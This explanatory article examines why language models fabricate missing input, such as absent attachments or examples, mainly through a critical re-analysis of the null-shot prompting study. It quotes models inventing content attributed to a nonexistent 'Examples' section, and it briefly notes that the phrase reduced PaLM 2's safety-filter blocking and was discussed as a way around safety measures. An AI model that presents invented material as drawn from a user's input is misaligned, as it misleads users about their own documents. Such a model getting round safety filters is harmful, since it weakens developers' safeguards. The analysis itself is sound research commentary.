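# Why language models invent missing input, and how this differs between model generations

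## When a prompt refers to something that is not there

People often write prompts that refer to material a language model never received, such as a file they forgot to attach, an image that failed to upload, a set of examples, or the result of a web search. Missing input is anything that a prompt treats as present but that is absent from the text, images and tool results available to the model. The model sometimes points out that the material is missing, but sometimes it answers as if the material were there, and it may describe it in detail, including invented figures.

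Take a user who types "Summarise the attached report. Does remote work lower productivity?" and presses send without attaching anything. The model might reply that it can see no attachment and ask for the file. This is flagging: telling the user that the input is missing. Or it might write a few sensible paragraphs saying that the effect of remote work depends on the job and that new staff tend to need more time with colleagues. It has then answered without the report and kept quiet about it. Or it might write that the report surveyed 1,200 employees at 14 firms and found a 4% rise in output. No such survey appears in anything the model received. This is fabrication: presenting invented content as if it came from the missing input. (When the missing input is an image, the confident description of it goes by the name of a mirage.)

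A user who has the report can easily check a fabrication by opening the report and looking for the 1,200 employees. The quiet general answer contains no claims about the document, so the user has nothing to look for. Every sentence in it may be true, and a real report on remote work probably contains similar sentences, so the answer passes for a bland summary. Researchers who study model outputs have the same problem, since a correct answer from general knowledge can look exactly like a correct answer from the input. The quiet answer differs from fabrication because it doesn't attribute its statements to the report. If the model added "The report finds that" to one of them, it would become a fabrication, even if the general statement is true.

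Part of a file can be missing from the prompt even when the user attached the whole file. *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (2026) describes how the software that converts an office document into text can silently drop parts of it. Some converters read only the main body of a Word file and skip footers, footnotes and text boxes. A model summarising a manual can then leave out a pressure limit printed outside the main body, with no sign in the summary that anything is missing.

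### What the model has to work with

Whether something is missing depends on the model's context, which is all the text, images and tool results it receives before it answers. *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, lists the developer's instructions, tool descriptions, outside data and earlier messages in the conversation as parts of the context.

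The university textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. Strictly, it predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the book's example, the text so far is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The software either picks a word at random according to the probabilities or takes the most likely one. If it picks "all", it adds that word to the end of the text and runs the model again, and "the" now has the highest probability, 0.77. This repeats until the model produces a special token that ends the response.

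If C is the context at the start and w₁ to wₙ are the tokens of the answer, the probability of the whole answer is

P(w₁, …, wₙ | C) = P(w₁ | C) × P(w₂ | C, w₁) × … × P(wₙ | C, w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

An attachment can influence the answer only if it is in C. If the file never arrived, C holds little more than the user's two sentences and the system prompt, the developer's standing instruction that the software silently places before them. Unless the software adds a note, no token marks where the report should have been. The model still computes a most probable next token after "Summarise the attached report", whether or not a report is there.

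The answer also depends on the model itself, which is a very large set of numbers called weights. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in an enormous body of text, and after each failure the training procedure adjusts the weights to make the right token more likely. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a sentence that begins "The author of 'A Room of One's Own' is". A model that learns to finish it correctly has learned that Virginia Woolf wrote the book. Knowledge stored in the weights this way is called parametric knowledge, as opposed to information in the model's context. The model's general remarks about remote work came from its parametric knowledge.

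A model that has only been pretrained continues text rather than doing what the text asks. Jurafsky and Martin describe an early failure in which a model given the prompt "Translate to French: The small dog" wrote "The small dog crossed the road." Instruction tuning is further training that teaches a model to follow requests. Developers collect tens or hundreds of thousands of instructions with suitable responses and train the model to predict each response given its instruction. Many recent models then go through another stage, which rewards correct answers to problems with a checkable solution, such as mathematics. A reasoning model is a model trained to write out a long chain of working before it answers.

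Few-shot prompting includes a few worked examples in the prompt, such as two multiple-choice questions with their answers before the one to be answered. Zero-shot prompting includes none. According to the textbook, the main benefit of examples seems to be that they show the task and the form the answer should take. A capable model can often work these out without examples, so it may well produce an answer when a prompt announces examples but contains none. Null-shot prompting deliberately tells a model to use an "Examples" section that the prompt does not contain.

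### What "the attached report" takes for granted

The user in the worked case never said that a report was attached, but the wording presupposed it. A presupposition is something a sentence takes for granted without asserting it, and phrases beginning with "the" are among the most common ways to introduce one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011) gives a standard test, which is that a presupposition usually survives when the sentence becomes a question or a denial. "It's the knave that stole the tarts", "It isn't the knave that stole the tarts" and "Is it the knave that stole the tarts?" all presuppose that somebody stole the tarts. Likewise, "Could you summarise the attached report?" and "Don't summarise the attached report yet" both presuppose an attachment. "If there is a report attached, summarise it" does not, because the if-clause makes the attachment an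 explicit condition.

In *Scorekeeping in a Language Game*, the philosopher Lewis (1979) explains how listeners cope when a speaker takes for granted something they didn't know. He compares conversation to baseball, where the score determines what counts as correct play. A conversation has something like a score too, and part of it is what the speakers currently take for granted. In baseball, a batter who walks to first base after three balls has broken the rules, and the walk does not turn three balls into four. But if someone says something that requires a missing presupposition, "straightway that presupposition springs into existence", and the remark becomes acceptable. Lewis called this the rule of accommodation. It holds other things being equal and within limits, and it needs the other party's silent consent. Someone who answers a remark about the king of France with "But France has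 three kings!" stops it from working.

In *What is Presupposition Accommodation, Again?*, the linguist von Fintel (2006) asks why listeners accept new information that a speaker takes for granted. In his example, a latecomer says "I had to take my daughter to the doctor" to people who didn't know about a daughter, and they accept without objecting that the latecomer has one. They may do so because they have no view of their own and trust the speaker to know, or because the point doesn't matter enough to them to interrupt.

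Both reasons are good, and they apply to most of what people type into chatbots. If a user requests a birthday message for "my daughter", a question about whether the daughter exists would be tiresome and would almost never reveal a mistake.

Accommodation cannot supply the missing report, though. It works by changing what people take for granted, so it can't help when a presupposition concerns facts that no change of mind will bring about. Von Fintel illustrates this with a comparison he borrows from the philosopher Thomason, that people who act as if they had no flat tyre still have one. He counts the actual history of the conversation among such facts. "Tonight, John is having dinner in New York, too" is unacceptable without prior context, because "too" needs some other diner whom the conversation has already brought up, and a listener's willingness to assume an earlier mention does not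 create one.

The phrase "the attached report" carries both sorts of presupposition. It presupposes that the user has a report, which a listener can accept on trust and which is probably true. It also presupposes that the report is attached, which is a claim about the conversation itself and is false. Accepting that claim anyway does not produce any text to summarise, as a human assistant would discover on trying to read the report.

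Linguists have known since Lewis that listeners resist accommodating controversial or surprising information, as Benbaji-Elhadad and Doron point out in *How is presupposition accommodation constrained, again?*. This resistance doesn't help when a prompt asks for a summary of a missing attachment, because it is unsurprising for such a request to come with an attachment.

Von Fintel describes one setting in which people reconstruct a record they never had. The first line of a novel can mention people and events as if the reader already knew them, and someone who joins a conversation halfway through is in much the same position. The newcomer can ask to be brought up to date, or can join in and work out what must have come before. Von Fintel distinguishes this reconstruction from ordinary accommodation. In the case of the missing report, asking corresponds to flagging that the report is missing.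 Working out what came before is harmless for a reader of novels, but it becomes fabrication if the newcomer presents the guesses as things that were actually said. Jurafsky and Martin write that language models tend to avoid asking clarifying questions, such as the "Which one?" a person asks when asked for the box and there are two.

Lewis and von Fintel were writing about people. Their account describes the mistake well, but it doesn't explain what causes it inside a model, which may produce the same output through a quite different process.

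### Errors that look similar

Invented content in a model's output is usually called hallucination, a term that covers much more than inventing missing input. The survey *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) sorts hallucinations by what the output conflicts with: the user's input, the model's own earlier text, or established facts about the world.

A wrong fact from memory belongs with the last of these. For example, a user asks who the mother of Afonso II of Portugal was, and the model names Queen Urraca of Castile instead of Dulce of Barcelona. The prompt is a complete question, so the fault lies in the model's parametric knowledge or in its use of it.

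In misreading, by contrast, the input is present but the model gets it wrong. In the survey's example, the user supplies a short text about playing basketball with a friend called Hill, and the model calls him Lucas in its summary.

The error closest to missing input is the false premise, where the prompt assumes something untrue about the world rather than about its own contents. *RefusalBench* (2025), which tests whether models decline questions about a supplied passage when they should, includes a question about the chief executive of "InnoTech, the Google subsidiary". Google does not own InnoTech, but the passage names the executive, and the test counts that name as correct because the ownership mistake doesn't affect the answer. A missing report is rarely as harmless, because the user is asking about the report itself.

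*RefusalBench* also includes questions whose accompanying passage lacks the needed fact. For example, "Who did Apex acquire?" comes with a passage that mentions a strategic acquisition without naming the company. The right response is abstention, which means declining to answer because there isn't enough basis for an answer. Abstention and flagging often go together, but either can occur alone. A model that replies "I can't help with that" to the request for a summary has abstained, but the user still doesn't know that the upload failed. If the model instead says no report came through and then offers general remarks on remote work, it has flagged the gap without abstaining.

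Fabrication from missing input has no natural place in the survey's scheme. An invented summary cannot conflict with a report that isn't there, and it may contradict no known fact. Zhang and colleagues do class everything unverifiable as conflicting with the facts, which would put the imaginary survey of 1,200 employees in the same group as the mother of Afonso II. That grouping hides a practical difference. To avoid the mistake about Afonso, a model needs to know some medieval genealogy, and to notice the false premise about InnoTech it needs to know who owns the company. To notice that no report is attached it needs no knowledge of the world at all, because the context contains a request and no report. (The manual that lost its pressure limit on the way in is harder, since what remains may look complete.)

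Fabrication in the plain case is therefore puzzling, because the model has everything it needs to say "nothing was attached". Why does it ever invent the report instead? The other question is whether newer models do this less. Answering it means comparing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4, the OpenAI models that ran ChatGPT in its first months, and then following the measurements through to the models of late 2026. The measurements come from independent researchers and from system cards, the test reports that developers publish with their models.

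## The experiment: telling models to use examples they were never given

Users forget attachments unpredictably, so it is easier to study missing input by leaving something out on purpose. In *Null-Shot Prompting*, Taveekitworachai, Abdullah and Thawonmas (2024) told ten models to consult an "Examples" section that none of the prompts contained, and compared each model's test scores with its scores on the same questions without that instruction.

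GPT-3.5 Turbo got about a third more algebra problems right when it was told to use examples it had never been given. GPT-4 Turbo gained nothing on those problems and did much worse on some other tests. These scores are a poor guide to how readily each model hallucinates, although the researchers connect the two, which would make the experiment a direct comparison of the two generations. Most of the evidence against their interpretation comes from the paper's own appendix.

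### How an imaginary section got into a prompt

The idea came by accident from an earlier project, in which the three researchers and some colleagues had a language model automatically improve a prompt for sorting messages from an online community into "toxic" and "clean". The best resulting prompt mentioned a "Prediction result" section three times and asked the classifier to consider the examples there. That section didn't exist; the model had made it up while rewriting the prompt. The researchers expected this to lower accuracy, but accuracy went up.

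They then wrote a general version that would fit any task, called the null-shot phrase. The phrase tells the model to look in an "Examples" section, then use the examples and other information it finds there "to perform the following task". It goes at the start of the prompt, before the question. Like "the attached report", it refers to something the prompt doesn't contain. Taveekitworachai and colleagues accept that a model ought to decline such a request or ask for the missing section, but they wanted to know what happens to the scores when it answers anyway.

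### The models, the tests and the scoring

The researchers tested leading commercial models of late 2023 and early 2024: PaLM 2 and Gemini 1.0 Pro from Google, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo from OpenAI, and Claude 2.1, Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus from Anthropic. These count as ten because PaLM 2 had separate text and chat versions and the researchers reached Gemini through two interfaces, probably with the same model behind both. Each model answered each question once, in a fresh conversation, with random sampling turned off.

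The experiment used eight main tests. AQuA has 254 algebra word problems with five options each, and GSM8K has 1,319 school arithmetic problems with no options. StrategyQA has 2,290 yes-or-no questions that require a few unstated facts, such as whether robes and pointy hats would be useful costumes for *Macbeth*. WinoGrande has 1,267 sentences with a gap and two ways to fill it. In one of them, clutter excites Leslie but not Derrick because cleaning energises one of them, and the model has to pick which. The chat version of PaLM 2 correctly picked Leslie without the null-shot phrase but wrongly picked Derrick with it. RACE-m and RACE-h are reading comprehension exams for middle and high schools. In ANLI, models decide whether a statement follows from a text, contradicts it or does neither. TriviaQA, from which 1,000 questions were sampled, has questions that models must answer from memory.

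The baseline was a zero-shot prompt with the same question and options but no null-shot phrase. Neither prompt contained any examples, so the only difference was the instruction to use some.

A script then looked for the answer in the model's response. For multiple-choice questions, it accepted a lone capital letter, a letter with a bracket such as "A)", or the first capital letter after "answer is". It checked the last line of the response first, then the first line. For arithmetic without options, it took the first number on one of those lines, and for trivia it only checked whether the right answer appeared anywhere in the response. Empty responses and those in which the script found nothing earned no credit.

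So a model that only writes "I can't see an Examples section, could you send it?" gets the same mark as a model that picks the wrong option, even though asking is the better response to missing input.

### What happened to the scores

The table gives the change in accuracy after adding the null-shot phrase, relative to the same model's accuracy without it.

| Model | AQuA | GSM8K | StrategyQA | WinoGrande | RACE-h | TriviaQA |
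|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +33.94% | +15.19% | +3.14% | −1.84% | −1.19% | +1.23% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | −0.52% | −1.53% | −17.39% | −24.06% | +0.42% | −0.94% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | +38.46% | +28.97% | −24.43% | −1.36% | +2.13% | −63.96% |
| Claude 3 Opus | −17.82% | −22.59% | −92.85% | −99.11% | +7.89% | −75.70% |

These percentages are relative changes, not percentage points. GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy on AQuA rose from 42.91% to 57.48%, or from 109 correct answers to 146. That is a rise of 14.57 percentage points, but a relative increase of 33.94%, because the 37 extra answers are 33.94% of 109. GPT-4 Turbo's fall of 0.52% on the same test is one fewer correct answer.

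Relative changes also look large when a model's starting score is very low. On HaluEval, a test of spotting hallucinations in other text, the chat version of PaLM 2 improved by 142% at judging summaries, but its accuracy rose only from 0.62% to 1.5% on questions with two possible answers. Claude 3 Haiku's 34.4% gain on ANLI took it from 28.58% to 38.42%, where guessing among the three options would give about 33%. Claude 2.1 scored only 2.21% on WinoGrande even without the null-shot phrase, where guessing would give 50%. A score that low must mean that the model mostly declined to choose, or that the script couldn't parse its answers.

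Ten models and eight tests make 80 combinations. Accuracy rose in 34 of them, and 20 of those rises were statistically significant. Averaged over the combinations, the phrase made no difference to whether the model answered correctly on about 84% of questions.

On MATH, a harder collection of 5,000 problems in seven topics, GPT-3.5 Turbo improved in every topic, from 1.68% in precalculus to 48.84% in number theory. GPT-4 Turbo improved only in counting and probability, by 1.22%. Taveekitworachai and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that hallucination is a form of creativity and that creativity helps with mathematics because a problem can be solved in many ways.

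Their explanation for the reading tests is easier to believe. A RACE prompt contains a long article, and a model could take the article to be the section the phrase refers to. The instruction would then be a reminder to read the article, which might help. Claude 3 Opus, whose scores fell sharply on most of the other tests, improved from 67.01% to 72.3% on RACE-h and never reported there that the examples were missing. GPT-4 Turbo's gains are too small to need explaining. On RACE-m it got four more questions right out of 1,436, which the researchers concede could be due to models' ordinary sensitivity to small changes in a prompt.

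### What the models wrote

Some of the responses printed in the paper's appendix contain clear fabrications, which accuracy scores don't reveal. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered that people can sell their time through the *Toronto Star*, and quoted an example "from the 'Examples' section" about offering tutoring and dog walking in classified advertisements. Asked for the best player at Euro 2012, it named Andrés Iniesta and cited an example consisting of the same statement. For a WinoGrande sentence about wine spilt on a bed and a blanket, it chose the bed and invented an example about the same three things. Claude 3 Haiku, given a geometry problem with angles of 43 and 67 degrees, wrote that the "Examples" section contained a problem with the same triangle and angles, and its solution.

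It is hard to see how these examples could have helped. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave its answer before the example in all three cases, so the example can't have influenced the answer. Haiku wrote its example first, but the example was the question with the answer filled in. The paper's guess is that the content comes from the models' weights, though most of what is in these four examples was already in the question or the answer.

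Other responses are harder to classify. When GPT-3.5 Turbo was asked how many hours a student called Kimo spends in class, it wrote that it could use the information in the examples section, then correctly calculated 272 hours from the numbers in the question. It attributed information from the question to the missing section, but it didn't make up an example.

Several models flagged the missing examples instead. GPT-4 Turbo did so without abstaining. Asked whether one blast from a double-barrelled shotgun would probably kill all of a squid's brains, it apologised for not having access to an "Examples" section, said it could answer from common knowledge, and chose "False". Claude 3 Opus both flagged and abstained on the question about *Macbeth*, asking for the examples instead of answering.

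In the main experiment, which accessed the models through programming interfaces, PaLM 2, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo never flagged the missing input. On the ChatGPT website, GPT-3.5 did reply that it couldn't see the section, but it then answered that the A57 road runs from Liverpool to Lincoln. The researchers suspect that the website was running a newer version.

For the models that did flag the missing examples, the paper counts the responses that include a phrase telling the user that the examples are unavailable. The next table shows some of these counts alongside the accuracy scores.

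| Model and test | Responses that flag the gap | Accuracy without the phrase | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, AQuA | 0.39% | 75.98% | 75.59% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, StrategyQA | 53.89% | 74.85% | 61.83% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro, TriviaQA | 64.70% | 70.20% | 25.30% |
| Claude 2.1, GSM8K | 14.03% | 78.92% | 63.91% |
| Claude 3 Opus, StrategyQA | 13.14% | 69.04% | 4.93% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, TriviaQA | 0.60% | 78.70% | 31.90% |

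GPT-4 Turbo flagged the missing examples in over half of its StrategyQA responses but in only one of its 254 AQuA responses. The instruction was the same and the examples were missing in both cases, so a model's tendency to flag the problem depends heavily on the task. The paper's explanation, which is a guess, is that numbers and calculations distract a model from the conflict in the prompt, while questions that need reasoning in words make the conflict easier to notice.

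### Does a larger gain mean more hallucination?

In *Large Language Models are Null-Shot Learners*, an earlier version of the paper, Taveekitworachai, Abdullah and Thawonmas (2024) proposed that the more a model gains from the null-shot phrase, the more it probably hallucinates. On this basis they ranked GPT-4 Turbo as the model that hallucinated least, followed by GPT-3.5 Turbo except in arithmetic, with PaLM 2 last. They considered the test easy to run because it works with any existing set of questions. The published version states this rule less plainly but still suggests that the phrase could help to detect hallucination.

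The idea has some merit, because a model that notices the examples are missing and stops will lose marks it could have kept by pretending to have them. In the table above, Gemini's drop on TriviaQA and Claude 2.1's drop on GSM8K are both about what one would expect if the models had flagged the missing examples instead of answering.

But how much flagging the gap lowers a model's accuracy depends on what the model does next. With the phrase, GPT-4 Turbo answered about 1,416 StrategyQA questions correctly, and only 1,056 of its responses didn't flag the gap, so at least 360 flagged it and still gave the right answer. A model that flags the gap and then answers from memory could lose no accuracy, and the proposed rule wouldn't distinguish it from a model that never detected the gap.

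The Claude models' scores fell much more than their flagging explains. Claude 3 Opus flagged the gap in 301 StrategyQA responses and got 113 questions right, which leaves more than 1,800 responses in neither group. Random guessing would have got about half of those right. Opus probably declined in words that the count missed, or answered in a form that the script couldn't read. On TriviaQA, Claude 3 Sonnet's correct answers fell from 787 to 319, while only six responses flagged the gap. Formatting can't explain that drop, because the script accepted the right answer anywhere in the response. Sonnet may have refused in other ways, but the published numbers aren't enough to tell.

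A model can also invent examples without gaining accuracy. GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy fell slightly on WinoGrande, where it invented the example about the wine, and Claude 3 Haiku's fell by 4.84% on MATH geometry, where it invented the example about the triangle. On AQuA, GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy did not improve, and it did not flag the missing examples. It might have ignored the phrase and solved the problems, or it might have described imaginary examples first, and its score would be the same either way.

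Models usually do better at arithmetic when they write out intermediate steps, because each step becomes part of the text they use to predict the next one. A phrase about examples might simply prompt a model to show its working. In the earlier version of the paper, Taveekitworachai and colleagues compare their method to zero-shot chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to think step by step, because both encourage the model to write more before its final answer.

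The published paper includes the numbers needed to check this. The researchers also tested an ordinary step-by-step prompt and a combined prompt that adds "step-by-step" to the end of the null-shot phrase.

| Accuracy | No added phrase | Null-shot | Step-by-step | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, AQuA | 42.91% | 57.48% | 57.48% | 55.51% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, GSM8K | 54.89% | 63.23% | 66.41% | 63.76% |
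| GPT-3.5 Turbo, MATH algebra | 38.92% | 55.43% | 57.79% | 57.54% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, AQuA | 75.98% | 75.59% | 75.59% | 77.17% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, GSM8K | 74.30% | 73.16% | 74.45% | 73.62% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, MATH algebra | 70.85% | 67.06% | 70.26% | 71.36% |

Asking GPT-3.5 Turbo to think step by step produced as many correct answers on AQuA as asking it to use imaginary examples, and slightly more on the other two tests. Adding imaginary examples to the step-by-step prompt didn't improve results on any of the three tests. GPT-4 Turbo gained almost nothing from the step-by-step prompt, presumably because it wrote out its working without being asked. If so, the difference between the two models in arithmetic comes from whether they write out their working by default, and has little to do with how readily they invent missing input. Counting the tokens in each response would be a simple way to check.

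The combined prompt gives mixed results elsewhere, and some of the apparent gains are misleading. Claude 3 Haiku's accuracy on RACE-m rose from 45.26% with the step-by-step prompt to 65.39% with the combined one, a relative gain of 44.46%, but Haiku scored 75.91% with no added phrase. GPT-4 Turbo's gain of 24.77% on WinoGrande recovered only part of the accuracy it had lost with the step-by-step prompt. Gemini 1.0 Pro fell from 66.42% to 1.05% on StrategyQA. The authors conclude from the many declines that reasoning reduces hallucination, but these declines, like the others, could equally come from refusals or unreadable answers.

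Google's safety filters probably explain the gains of the text version of PaLM 2. The filters sometimes blocked a response, so the script received an empty string and the question counted as wrong. The null-shot phrase made this much rarer. On WinoGrande, PaLM 2 returned 124 empty responses without the phrase and 11 with it. Longer working can't explain the gains, because the model tended to answer multiple-choice questions with a single character.

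Leaving out the empty responses removes almost all of the gain. PaLM 2 was right in 80.6% of its remaining WinoGrande responses without the phrase and 80.7% with it. On StrategyQA, the same calculation turns a gain into a small loss, from 71.1% to 68.6%, and on TriviaQA accuracy falls from 71.5% to 70.7%. These comparisons are only approximate, because the blocked questions may have been easier or harder than the rest. Taveekitworachai and colleagues noticed that the phrase reduced blocking and discuss it as a possible way around safety measures. The reduced blocking also undermines the ranking in the earlier version, where PaLM 2 was ranked most prone to hallucination largely because its scores rose.

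**The wording of the instruction.** The researchers tried three shorter versions of the phrase on GPT-3.5 Turbo:

- V1: 'Utilize examples and information from the "Examples" section to perform the following task.'
- V2: 'Look at examples in the "Examples" section and perform the following task.'
- V3: 'Perform the following task as demonstrated in the "Examples" section.'

On AQuA, V1 raised accuracy by 36.7%, V2 by 10.09% and V3 by 27.52%, compared with 33.94% for the full phrase. GPT-3.5 Turbo got 149 questions right with V1 and 120 with V2, even though both refer to the same missing section. If the invented examples caused the gains, such a small change in the instruction shouldn't matter so much.

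The paper describes V3 as less effective than the full phrase on all the main tests, but its figures contradict this. V3 gained 15.88% on GSM8K, compared with 15.19% for the full phrase, and it also did slightly better on RACE-m and ANLI. Only mentioning a demonstration is enough to produce most of the arithmetic gain.

The researchers also tried moving the full phrase to the end of the prompt. GPT-3.5 Turbo kept its gains on AQuA and GSM8K, but its accuracy on WinoGrande dropped from 59.98% to 18.55%. The researchers suggest that models give more weight to the start of a prompt. A simpler possibility is that the phrase ends with "the following task", and no task follows it at the end of the prompt. An accuracy of 18.55% is far below chance on a two-way choice, which again suggests that many responses contained no answer the script could read.

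All of these variants still refer to the missing section. The researchers would have needed a control such as "Read the question carefully and perform the following task" to find out whether the imaginary examples matter. Without one, the experiment can't rule out that almost any opening instruction would produce the gain.

### Smaller models

Taveekitworachai and colleagues also tested eleven smaller models. Seven were Pythia models, which have only been pretrained, and four were Qwen1.5 models tuned for chat, the largest with 7 billion weights. In both families, scores with and without the phrase mostly rose together as the models got larger. The main exception was reading comprehension, where the phrase helped some Pythia models on RACE-m and consistently hurt the Qwen models. The researchers conclude that only larger models respond to null-shot prompting.

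The results in the earlier version suggest the opposite. The phrase improved the pretrained Llama 2, also with 7 billion weights, by 10.53% on GSM8K and 14.83% on RACE-h, while the chat model lost 16.03% on RACE-h. Taveekitworachai and colleagues took this to show that the effect depends on how much a model hallucinates rather than on its size. Supporting that explanation would require a separate measure of hallucination, because it would be circular to infer hallucination from a gain and then use it to explain the same gain.

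### What a direct test would need

To measure fabrication, a grader would have to read each response and record whether the model flagged the missing section and whether it attributed any content to it. The grader would mark the correctness of the final answer separately. They would also need a rule for cases like the student's timetable, in which the model attributes facts from the question to the missing section. A response that flags the gap and then answers from general knowledge would no longer count against the model.

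The test would also need a neutral instruction of similar length, to show how much any opening sentence changes the score. A prompt with a real "Examples" section would show whether the model uses examples when it has them, and whether it ever claims that they are missing. Collecting several responses to each question would help estimate chance variation, which matters with only 254 questions. The researchers published their raw data, so anyone could grade the 2024 responses this way without running the models again.

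No one seems to have repeated the original experiment on models from 2025 or 2026. The closest study is *Prior Prompt Engineering for Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (Taveekitworachai, Manakul and colleagues, 2025), which used a prompt inspired by the null-shot phrase with Qwen2.5-7B. This prompt asks the model to list relevant examples before answering. It does not say that the examples already exist, so a model that makes some up is doing what the user asked.

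This prompt alone did not help much. Accuracy rose from 55.6% to 56.8% on MATH-500, a selection of 500 mathematics problems, but fell from 37.35% to 32.53% on problems from the AMC 12, a school mathematics competition. On the harder AIME competition, the model answered one more question out of 30 correctly. Its score on a programming test fell from 72.6% to zero because it produced no code that the grading software could parse. Its answers on the other tests grew from an average of 1,036 tokens to 1,219.

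The researchers then trained the model with the prompt in place, rewarding it for answering mathematics problems correctly and for using the required layout. It averaged 47.6% across five tests, compared with 40.62% for the original model and 46.99% for one trained with an ordinary step-by-step prompt. But it had largely stopped giving examples. An automatic classifier found 57 examples in its responses, compared with 77 from the original model and 159 when the prompt was used without training. Its answers were also shorter than before training, and the researchers describe them as somewhat like ordinary step-by-step reasoning.

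## Where the invented content comes from

A model that invents a missing example can draw only on the prompt and its own weights. The prompt makes some continuations much more likely than others. A phrase like "use the examples in that section" normally appears in text that does contain examples, and these normally resemble the question that follows. The weights supply what such examples tend to look like. GPT-3.5 Turbo, for instance, invented an example about tutoring and dog walking, which is what one would expect beside a question about selling one's time.

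### The missing material as an unknown

Suppose an ideal predictor of text has to answer a prompt that refers to missing material. It can't tell what the material was, so it considers every possibility and weights each one by its probability:

P(y | x) = Σₑ P(e | x) P(y | x, e)

Here x is the prompt as the model received it, y is a possible answer, and e is one possible version of the missing material, such as a particular set of examples. P(e | x) is the probability of that version given the prompt, and P(y | x, e) is the probability of y if that version were in the context. Summing the products over all possible versions (Σₑ) gives P(y | x), the probability of the answer given the prompt alone.

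Next-token prediction doesn't require a model to represent e explicitly or to list possible examples. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this kind of inference as amortised, meaning that the model learns the computationally demanding rule once, during pretraining, and then reuses it without working through the calculation.

An invented case shows what the formula implies. A user writes "Label this review as in the examples above" and pastes "Cold pasta, but the waiter was so kind that we'll be back". The possible labels are "positive" and "negative", and there are no examples above. The missing examples could have followed one of three schemes, judging the customer's overall opinion, the food alone or the service alone. From the prompt, the model gives these schemes weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Under the first and third schemes this review has a 0.9 chance of being "positive",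 and under the food scheme only 0.1. The total is

0.7 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.74

so the model will probably answer "positive".

Suppose one real example had arrived, "Bland soup, but the staff made our evening", with the label "negative". Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence, multiplies each scheme's weight by the chance of that label under the scheme, then rescales the results so they add up to 1.

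| Scheme | Weight with no example | Chance of this example's label | Weight after the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall opinion | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.27 |
| Food only | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.69 |
| Service only | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.04 |

A single example lowers the probability of "positive" for the pasta review from 0.74 to 0.35, which reverses the answer. With no example, the weights don't change. If the user's examples judged only the food, the model will probably give the wrong label, and the user won't be able to tell from a one-word answer.

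The model might instead begin by writing "The examples above label reviews by overall opinion". This invented statement raises the chance of "positive" to 0.9, although the user has supplied no new information. Averaged over the three labeling schemes the model might have written down, the chance is still 0.74.

The three schemes also leave out a fourth possibility, that the user supplied no examples. If the model gave that enough weight, the most likely response would be to point out that the examples are missing.

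### Examples as evidence about the task

In-context learning is doing a new task from examples in the prompt, with no change to the model's weights. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, proposed that models use the examples as evidence of what the task is. Documents tend to stick to one underlying pattern, which the researchers call a concept. A short biography, for example, often goes from a name to a nationality to an occupation. A model that predicts such documents well has to infer the concept behind them. Given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 gives "Polish" the highest probability.

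Their equation has the same form as the one above, with the concept in place of e. Their proof multiplies the weight of each wrong concept relative to the right one by exp(n·r), where n is the number of examples and r settles at a negative value if the concepts are distinct enough, so the factor shrinks towards zero as examples accumulate. With no examples, only the prior weights and the question itself can make one concept outweigh another.

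To test the theory, Xie and colleagues trained small models on an artificial language of 1,000 documents, about 10 million tokens in all, built from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples, but not when the training documents all came from one concept or were random sequences unrelated to any concept. In one setting the models did better with no examples than with a few, possibly because the layout of the examples differed from that of the training documents.

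If examples mainly identify the task, errors in them should do little harm. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* with six models, the largest being GPT-3, on up to 26 sets of classification and multiple-choice questions. They normally put 16 examples in the prompt, with either correct or random labels. Random labels lowered scores by 0 to 5 percentage points, averaging 2.6 in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. Replacing the example texts with unrelated sentences lowered scores more, by 3 to 16 points in most of the models. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label from the text.

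These results support Jurafsky and Martin's view that examples mainly show the task and the form of the answer. A question with its options printed underneath already shows much of this, which helps explain why a missing "Examples" section can affect a model's performance so little. Still, even wrongly labelled examples usually work better than none.

*What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) separates two abilities that these experiments mix together. Task recognition means identifying a familiar task and applying what the model learned about it in pretraining. Task learning means picking up a new rule from the pairs of inputs and labels. The researchers isolated recognition by giving the examples random labels. They isolated learning by replacing the labels with arbitrary numbers, letters or symbols, used consistently within each prompt, and removing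 any description of the task.

They ran both tests on 16 datasets with models from three families, ranging from 350 million to 175 billion weights. Recognition hardly improved with model size or more examples. Even the smallest GPT-3 model, given eight examples, beat guessing by about 10 points. Learning depended heavily on both model size and the number of examples. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with arbitrary labels as with ordinary correct ones.

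When the examples are missing, task recognition can still work from the rest of the prompt, but task learning can't, because it depends on the examples. A model asked to sort reviews "as in the examples above" may recognise the task as sentiment labelling and do it competently, but it can't learn that this user labels every review mentioning a late delivery "negative", even if the rest of the review is kind.

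Later studies disagree about whether examples can override what a small model already expects. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) concludes that small models cannot adopt swapped labels, such as "positive" for a bad review. But *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that every model it tested, including some with fewer than 1.5 billion weights, learned swapped labels on one group of tasks.

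### What happens inside the model

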